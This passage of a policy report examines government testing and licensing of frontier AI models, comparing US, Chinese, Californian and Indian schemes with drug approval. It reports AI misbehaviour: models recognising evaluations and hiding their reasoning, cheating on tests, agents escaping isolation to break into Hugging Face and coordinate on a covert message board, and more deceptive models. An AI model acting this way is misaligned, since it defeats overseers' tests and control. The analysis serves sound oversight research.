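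During the review, a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log in detail who uses it. Several officials would take part, with no single agency in charge. Officials encouraged companies to send versions as close as possible to the one they plan to release. This makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

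In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they argued that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Smaller and open-source developers had mostly been absent from the briefings. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had noted in August that firms without a briefing might have to decide whether to opt in to rules they hadn't seen.

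The order explicitly classifies the benchmark, and there are good reasons to keep it secret. A published list of hacking tests would help developers train models to do well on them, and might reveal to attackers which weaknesses worry the government. It is much less clear why the government needs to hide who counts as a trusted partner, how long a review lasts or what a company can do if it disagrees with the result. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) observes that the order does not classify the framework itself, and policymakers had expected to see it.

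### Whether the scheme is a licence

The main evidence that it is comes from the weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led to the shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been planning an open launch. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that on the same day Anthropic announced that the department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day.

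The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. Companies saw what happened to Anthropic, so a government request now carries an implicit threat. The Center is a liberal opponent of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view from the right. It calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get approval.

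The administration's reply rests on clause 3(c) and is legally correct, because a developer that skips the review breaks no rule in the order. Just Security adds that the president could not have created a compulsory licence without relying on an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The order does not invoke any statute. The companies have also accepted the arrangement, although OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default".

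The legal reply leaves open how the scheme works in practice. The Commerce Department can restrict a model under export-control law without using section 3, and section 5 preserves that power. But the department acted against Anthropic seven weeks before officials finished the framework, so the episode shows that the government has leverage over developers. It does not show that the framework's terms are coercive. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and GPT-5.6 was in limited release for only 13 days.

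A clearer test would be a developer that declined a review, launched its model and suffered no consequences, but there is no public example of one. Until there is, the scheme is probably best described as voluntary in law, though the largest American developers have strong reasons to treat it as compulsory. For them it may be worse in some ways than a formal licence, because it lacks the standard to meet, the deadline for a decision and the right of appeal that a licensing statute would normally contain.

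The lack of rules can still benefit large companies. Just Security argues that leading firms gain from helping to choose who receives early access, and that smaller competitors will struggle to keep up. It cites a law firm's advice that companies should approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. The Center for American Progress also worries about political favouritism, because nothing made public so far would stop an administration from giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other.

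### What early testing can achieve

Most critics of licensing object to the power it would give the government rather than to testing itself. A danger is easiest to deal with while the developer still holds every copy of the model. For example, Anthropic was able to restrict Mythos Preview to a few users after finding how good it was at hacking.

But the company made that discovery itself, so it supports early testing in general more than testing by governments. Officials can add a few things that developers cannot easily provide. They know classified details about weapons and hostile states' hacking methods, can compare models from several companies using the same tests, and have no product to sell. Outside testing also reduces what a firm can gain by not looking for harm, which is the temptation in Figueroa and colleagues' model.

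AISI's work on safeguards offers some evidence of practical benefit. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They could still break every system they tested. AISI had been working with companies on their safeguards and probably contributed to the improvement, but the companies also had their own reasons to make it.

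Tests of closed models also give early warning of abilities that will soon be available to everyone. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a bank that learns of a new hacking ability when a closed model is tested has perhaps half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

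### Models that notice tests

Testing before release assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its behaviour matches its developer's intentions.

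Suppose testers give a model 1,000 opportunities to misbehave and it never does. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. But if a popular model had a million similar opportunities a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean almost 3,000 incidents daily.

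Now suppose that the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of the runs. Only 40 of the 1,000 runs show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 7%, more than twenty times the limit if all 1,000 runs counted.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would have otherwise. Testers can check this by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but when 96% of runs mention one, few are left for comparison. More realistic scenarios would help. Reading the model's reasoning would too, but AISI finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down and are better able to control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. A model might therefore suspect a test without leaving any sign of it.

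A model's awareness that it is being tested is a much bigger problem for some risks than for others. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed the network was real, but if it fails, it may have been unable or may not have tried. Likewise, good behaviour in a test for deception is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Pre-release tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

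Cheating makes even success harder to interpret, because a model that gets the answer from the testing software hasn't shown that it can hack the target. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating but treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. It set off a security alert and did no damage. The test score alone would have shown only a failure, not this more worrying behaviour.

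### How quickly results age

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network. The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in, lasted only until the autumn. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's summer generation, never got through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported on 1 December that both models had solved it without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

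The result shows that a test can go from too hard to too easy within months. Once every serious model passes, AISI can no longer use the range to tell them apart and has to build a harder one. The result does not show that a customer could use either model to take over a well-guarded company for the same price, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

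This is a problem for any law that relies on a fixed threshold. If the NSA defined a covered model by what Mythos Preview could do in April, many more models might qualify by the following spring. Officials would have to review them all or raise the threshold, even though a model just below the new threshold would be as dangerous as it was before. Better defences could justify raising it, but limited staff would be a poor reason.

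A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Fine-tuning, new tools or a weaker filter can change the risk after testing. CAISI's agreements partly address this by allowing assessment after release, though the developer still decides whether to take part.

### Time, tools and safeguards

Thirty days is a short time to test a system that can work for many hours on a single task, and the Congressional Research Service lists an insufficient review period among the scheme's possible weaknesses. Testers have to set up the model, learn how to get its best performance, run each task several times and check the records for cheating. Attackers are far more numerous and have no deadline. If AISI's experts need several hours to break a model's safeguards, that time is an estimate of the effort required, and less skilled attackers could still break them through persistence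 or by copying someone else's method.

Safety incidents can also interrupt government testing. In August the AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during a test (see the later chapter on harm before release). It resumed most evaluation work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Models released during the pause may have missed those tests. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It has since restricted that access, which makes the tests safer but could also make them less realistic.

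Testers need to know what a model can do without safeguards, how well the safeguards hold, and which tools customers will get. A model with a web browser, a large computing budget and software for coordinating several copies can do much more than the same model in a chat window. Safeguards reduce what users can do with a model. One test could not have described the risk of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, because their safeguards differ.

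### Deeper access and repeated tests

Supporters of testing can answer some of these objections by asking for more access. CAISI already receives models without safeguards. Access to a model's reasoning text helps testers recognise when the model is cheating or has identified a task as a possible test, and access to training data could show whether it was trained on similar tests. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make much of this access compulsory. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would be an attractive target for attackers. The logs and secure storage in the White House framework would reduce that risk but not remove it.

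Repeating tests after release handles outdated results and changes to tools better than testing only before release. But it cannot replace a check before release when the harm would come all at once. For harms that build up gradually, a short test before release followed by regular tests may reveal more than a single long review.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a similar approach on 7 October 2026. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a six-point plan, without legislative text, under which NIST would set standards for frontier models and update them as risks change. Government and third-party testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Review would be closer for systems that have dangerous capabilities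 or can improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. The standards would also cover open-source models.

The plan would divide the testing by expertise. A Democratic committee aide suggested that national security specialists might test whether a model could design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division is sensible because AISI's experience suggests that the two kinds of test fail for different reasons. The government would also need to hire fewer kinds of specialist, though someone would have to check the private testers.

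Cantwell's plan differs from the White House's approach mainly in making participation compulsory. It does not yet specify what would happen to a developer that refused a test or released a model after a bad result. The aide said penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and that senators would work out enforcement when they turned the plan into a bill.

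## Permission to release: licences, filings and powers to block

Neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a developer from releasing a model that does badly in its tests, but several legislatures and ministries have tried to create that power. Their schemes differ in who has to act before a release and in what happens if the authority does nothing, though people tend to call them all licensing.

American drug law has at different times allowed and barred the sale of a new drug when the regulator has not acted. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than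 10,000 children, nearly all of them outside the United States. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, manufacturers have needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

### Four designs

Under an approval rule, the developer cannot release a model until the authority gives permission. Under an objection rule, the developer notifies the authority and may release the model unless the authority blocks it within a limited time. A filing rule requires the developer to submit documents and test results for the authority to record. Under the last design, no authority is involved before release. The law forbids the release of models that are too dangerous, and each developer judges whether its own models are.

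| Design | Who acts before release | If the authority stays silent | Example | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Developer applies, authority decides | No release | India's advisory of 1 March 2024 | Replaced after two weeks |
| Objection | Developer gives notice, authority may object | No ban | Romney's Senate bill of 2024 | Lapsed |
| Filing | Developer submits tests and documents | Release on paper, delay in practice | China's rules for public generative AI | In force |
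| Self-applied standard | Developer alone | Release, with possible penalties later | California's SB 1047; New York's RAISE Act as passed | Vetoed; amended |

The default matters most when an agency is short of staff. Suppose an office can review 12 models a year and developers submit 20. Under an approval rule, eight models are still waiting after one year and 16 after two. Under an objection rule, eight models a year are released without review. Only the approval rule gives companies a reason to lobby for a better-funded office, because the shortage delays their releases instead of exposing the public to the risks of unreviewed models.

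### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes close to an approval rule but is not one. The text that the U.S. Senate published in September 2025 would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. The bill uses the common threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs, and a company would count as a developer as soon as it took steps to begin a run that large.

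The department would offer classified tests, with attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and would arrange outside assessments where feasible. It would look for signs of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and deception, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". It is hard to see how anyone could test an unreleased model for its effect on the labour market.

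The department would send each developer a report on the risks it found. There is no pass mark, so a developer that has taken part and handed over what officials asked for needs no further permission. But the bill sets no deadline for the tests or for requests for material. An official who kept asking for more could hold up a launch for months, much as Kelsey did with thalidomide, and the developer might not know whether it was complying.

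The bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. A company with tens of billions in revenue could afford that, although the bill sets no maximum.

Congress would keep the larger decisions. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the law covers, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. This protects developers from an agency that wants to widen its powers, but it could also leave the law's threshold at 10²⁶ operations while smaller models became dangerous. Within 360 days the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In effect, the bill would make developers take tests for several years so that Congress could decide whether to license them.

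The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and a year later its sponsors were still asking for a vote. They wrote in a letter to congressional leaders, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

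### Powers to object

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators from both parties introduced a bill that came closer to a real veto. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have set up an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The office would design an evaluation, and developers would run it themselves and send in the results. When notified of a planned release, the office could review it, and would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice.

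It could then prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. To do so, it had to notify the developer within five days of finishing the review and explain its decision. The developer could request another review, again lasting up to 90 days.

The bill measured these risks against a baseline of what a person could do without a covered model. A model that only repeated what is in a chemistry textbook would therefore have counted as adding no risk. Because the baseline excluded only covered models, it would have risen as smaller models improved, and officials might have found fewer grounds for a ban each year even if the absolute danger was growing. The office could not require tests for any other kind of risk, so a tendency to deceive its operators would not have been enough to keep a model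 off the market.

Romney introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended and he retired, so it had no chance of passing. The idea came back in September 2026. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill for the most capable models. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

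Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test products. Stan pointed out that nobody had published a text. The senators also disagreed about who should run the tests.

Without a text, it is unclear whether officials would need a judge's agreement to block a model or the developer would have to sue to overturn a ban. If officials needed a judge's agreement, the release would go ahead by default, and the government would have to prove its case with evidence that might be classified. If a ban took effect at once, even a successful lawsuit could come too late for the developer, because most models would lose their commercial value before a six-month court case ended. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July 2026 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra,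 eight weeks later.

The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump had already suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules, because existing powers were adequate. On 7 October, the day Cantwell published her plan, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers for harm (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In late November, Democrats still hoped to move quickly on regulation, and one senator proposed a select committee on AI (Bangor Daily News, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

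### China's filing system

China's is the only one of these schemes to have operated at scale. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot. The measures do not cover a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

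A technical document from February 2024 sets out the assessment. The provider lists at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as content that undermines state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It draws a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, a limit meant to discourage providers from blocking everything.

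The provider sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, which passes them to the national office. Although this is formally a filing, in practice providers wait for the regulator to accept it, and officials run their own tests. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, when the regulator cleared it along with several competitors. An employee of another Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months.

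The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Companies that build a product on a model already on the list can use a simpler registration, and 105 had done so. These figures are evidence that requiring permission before release need not halt an AI industry, and Chinese companies went on to produce the best open-weight models in the world. But the tests mainly concern what a chatbot may say, and checking a sample of 1,000 questions is much quicker than checking whether a model could help to make a pathogen. China's experience therefore indicates that a large bureaucracy can process hundreds of applications, but how long a serious safety review would take remains uncertain.

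### Standards that developers apply to themselves

California's SB 1047 took the opposite approach. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and every version barred dangerous releases. Under the final text, a developer could not make a covered model available for commercial or public use if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer did not need anyone's permission to release a model, but it had to judge the risk itself and be ready to defend that judgment if the attorney general sued.

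Most of the argument in Sacramento was over what happened when a developer got this wrong. The bill's first version would have required developers to submit safety certifications, signed under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division. Legislators removed the division and the perjury clause in August. They also replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the more familiar "reasonable care", and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty for a first violation could be up to $10 million.

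Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that this could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller models. This objection to the bill's threshold would apply equally to a licensing law with the same threshold, so it gives no reason to prefer either design.

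New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amended it, and the amended law (covered in a later chapter) replaces the ban with disclosure requirements. California's SB 53 has no such ban either.

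A self-applied standard costs little, doesn't make developers wait for approval and uses the knowledge of the people who know the model best. But it depends on those people judging the risk honestly a few weeks before a launch. "Unreasonable" has no agreed meaning for a risk that has never materialised, and a court would probably define it only after an accident. Negligence law works this way for cars and ladders, where courts can draw on thousands of earlier cases, but the first case for frontier AI might be a catastrophe.

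Several American campaign groups object to the principle as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders in which Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others insisted that the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits. Such a standard could still leave the release decision to the developer, as long as it was specific enough for an auditor to check.

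### India's two weeks of permission

India's attempt to require government approval for some AI models failed for reasons largely unrelated to the merits of licensing. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March the information technology ministry told platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to report within 15 days on what they had done to comply.

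The advisory did not define "under-tested", name an office that would grant permission or set out how to apply. Founders and investors were alarmed, since almost any new model could count as unreliable. Within days a minister said the rule was meant for large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, although the text contained no such exemption. Lawyers also doubted that the ministry could require a permit through an advisory. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and asking platforms to label unreliable models instead.

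Before an approval rule takes effect, it needs a definition of what it covers, an office with staff and a deadline for decisions, because from then on a developer that gets no answer cannot release. A vague disclosure rule can work badly at first and improve later. The Gemini episode also shows that a safety permit can easily begin as a response to political embarrassment.

### The comparison with drugs

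*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) brought licensing into the academic debate. Its two dozen authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers find it hard to make a released model reliably safe, and that models spread quickly. It called for governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance. One option for enforcement was to require a licence to deploy a model. The paper noted that licences are normal in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

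In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether AI could be regulated like drugs. They define approval regulation as a minimum amount of experiment combined with a government licence that depends on the results, so a permit without an agreed experiment does not qualify. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can assign sensible probabilities to some of the harms. AI risks can also spread well beyond the user, while a bad drug mostly injures the patient who takes it.

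An application for a new drug names a disease, a dose and a group of patients. Doctors may prescribe the drug for something else, but it still acts on a human body. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the named disease. This makes licensing harder, but an authority could specify the danger instead of the use. Under Romney's bill, the only test was whether a model increased five kinds of risk. This approach works for weapons and hacking, but much less well for harms such as discrimination, which depend on who uses the model and what for.

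The method of testing is a bigger problem. A drug trial gives some patients the treatment and others a placebo, and usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. The company and the FDA can agree in advance what result would count as success. AI testers have no comparable standard. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave better if it suspects that it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected in AISI's tests.

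People who make this comparison sometimes overrate drug trials, which have the same statistical limits as AI tests. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in 2,000. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later, after millions of prescriptions, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Approval works for drugs because monitoring continues afterwards and because a bad drug harms patients one at a time rather than in a sudden catastrophe.

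A drug stays the same after approval, whereas a hosted AI model may change every few weeks. A tablet sold in ten years' time will contain the same molecule that patients took in the trial, and the manufacturer needs permission for major changes in how it makes the tablet. An authority that required a new approval for each change to a model would soon be overwhelmed, but if it required none, the model in use would no longer be the one it had approved.

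American regulators have found a partial answer in medical devices. Since 2022 manufacturers of AI-based devices have been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, which describes what the company may alter and how it will test the result. Updates within the plan need no further permission. A frontier developer could offer a similar plan, with an agreed set of tests and a promise to seek fresh approval if a score crossed a set threshold. Such a plan would suit routine fine-tuning better than a new generation of models, whose abilities nobody can describe in advance.

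The comparison supports a permit that covers a few specific dangers, with a fixed list of tests and an approved plan for updates. It gives much less support to having an agency certify a general-purpose model as safe. Carpenter and Ezell recommend that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests before deciding.

### Delay, capture and free speech

Drug approval is also the usual example of the drawbacks of requiring permission. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients fell by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. Later economists attributed part of the fall to other causes, since fewer new drugs also appeared in countries that had not changed their laws, but few dispute that the rules had some effect.

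Officials have a reason to be slow, because everyone hears about a dangerous product they approve, while the people who would have benefited from a delayed one rarely know it. The FDA at least has to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. Under Romney's bill, the review office would have considered only whether the developer had reduced the risks enough, not possible benefits such as faster medical research. A deadline would limit the harm from delay, but it would have to be short, because a 90-day review of GPT-5.6 that began at its launch would have ended a month after its successor came out.

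George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Frontier AI looks vulnerable to this because only a few companies understand the models, they pay far more than the government does, and the same specialists move between them. In a September 2026 post that Solender cites, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. Stigler would answer that they hardly ever do, and that when they call for regulation, they expect it to hurt someone else more.

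The burden on smaller companies depends a good deal on the threshold. A review that costs $5 million in staff time and legal fees would take 0.05% of the budget of a developer spending $10 billion a year, but 10% of the budget of one spending $50 million. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts most small companies for now. It will exempt fewer as computing gets cheaper unless it is raised, which would require an act of Congress under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A revenue threshold would exempt small companies more reliably, but it would also exempt those with dangerous models.

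A licence would also face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing until an official agrees. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required any such scheme to provide a quick decision and prompt court review, and to put the burden of proof on the censor. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licences for encryption software were an unconstitutional prior restraint because source code is a form of expression. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

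It is uncertain how far these cases apply to AI. Model weights are billions of numbers that no person reads, so they resemble an essay less than source code does. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. A law aimed at a model's ability to design weapons or break into computers would be easier to defend than one aimed at the content of its output. An American court would almost certainly strike down an assessment like China's, which includes a list of forbidden opinions.

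Drafters can also use *Freedman* as a guide. Romney's bill had a deadline and a duty to give reasons, and the 2026 Senate draft would allow a challenge in court. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no deadline and no special provision for review, so it might be more vulnerable to a legal challenge even though it blocks less.

### Whether developers stop themselves

These costs might be unnecessary if developers held back dangerous models on their own. The standard argument that they won't is about incentives. Suppose two companies each have a model of doubtful safety. If both wait, each earns 6. If both release, each earns 3, because accidents damage the whole industry. If only one releases, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. Each company earns more by releasing, whatever its rival does (8 instead of 6, or 3 instead of 1), so both release and earn half what they would have earned by waiting. A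 rule that held both back would leave both better off. That may be why leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, as Rozen reported, though they might simply prefer fewer rivals.

OpenAI's conduct that summer is the best evidence of how strong this pressure is. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of cyber risks.

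OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not follow, and insisted a week later that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI waited while its competitor went ahead, which in the example above should give a company its worst result.

GPT-6 Astra, however, came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. A limited group of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some frontier training after the company's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and then smaller-scale work under tighter controls. The company held back certain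 larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. By the time of the release, OpenAI had rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, a first for its models, and it kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, as OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains.

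Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. No law required OpenAI to cancel the launch, and no official had publicly asked it to. The decision is evidence against the claim that a developer in a race will never stop itself.

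OpenAI also lost fairly little by skipping this update. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a leading product, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Missing one update is far less damaging than giving up a whole generation while a rival takes the market. The timing also makes it hard to call the restraint entirely voluntary. The Hugging Face break-in had happened two months earlier, senators were discussing a power to block models, and a scandal over a deceptive model would have strengthened their case. A company might show less restraint once the threat of a law had passed.

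Outsiders know about a model that failed OpenAI's tests and stayed off the market, but they don't know how many models passed only because the standard was low, or whether another developer has released something that would have failed the same tests. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and could change either. A permit with published criteria would hold its competitors to the same standard, so withholding GPT-6.1 Astra would have put OpenAI at even less of a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's refusal to slow down in August is a better argument for such a rule than anything OpenAI did, because it shows that one company's caution does little to restrain others.

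## Models used inside the developer or published as open weights

A rule that takes effect at release does not apply to a model the developer keeps for itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed such a model, which it called Model 2. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A release rule is also much less effective once a developer has published a model's weights.

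### How an unreleased model can do harm

Models used inside a company often differ from the versions customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often use internal "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's code, write to experimental programs or start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

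One danger is theft, because an unreleased model may be better than anything on sale and therefore valuable to a rival or a foreign government. Developers can isolate their networks, limit which employees have access and use hardware that makes weights harder to copy. But these measures cost money and slow research, so Kwon and Casper think competition pushes companies towards weaker security.

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the European think tank CFG, cites Meta's LLaMA as a model that spread without its developer's consent. Meta began sharing the weights with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate. The weights leaked from a limited release, but a theft from a laboratory would have had much the same result.

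An unreleased model can also do damage by acting outside the limits its developer has set. This concern was mostly theoretical until 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

The third danger is using models to build other models without enough supervision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry that a company could unknowingly use a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, for AI research. The model could then gain access to more computing power or interfere with safety work, and later models might inherit the problem. They also fear that a company whose models rapidly improved their successors could gain enormous power before the public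 or the government noticed.

This is the most speculative of the three, since Stix and colleagues described scenarios rather than events. It is also the hardest to deal with afterwards, because a flaw in one model could affect every model it helped to build.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a test in which tens of thousands of agents tried to exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests, and had given the agents no direct internet access. Some of them reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat on the test.

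METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

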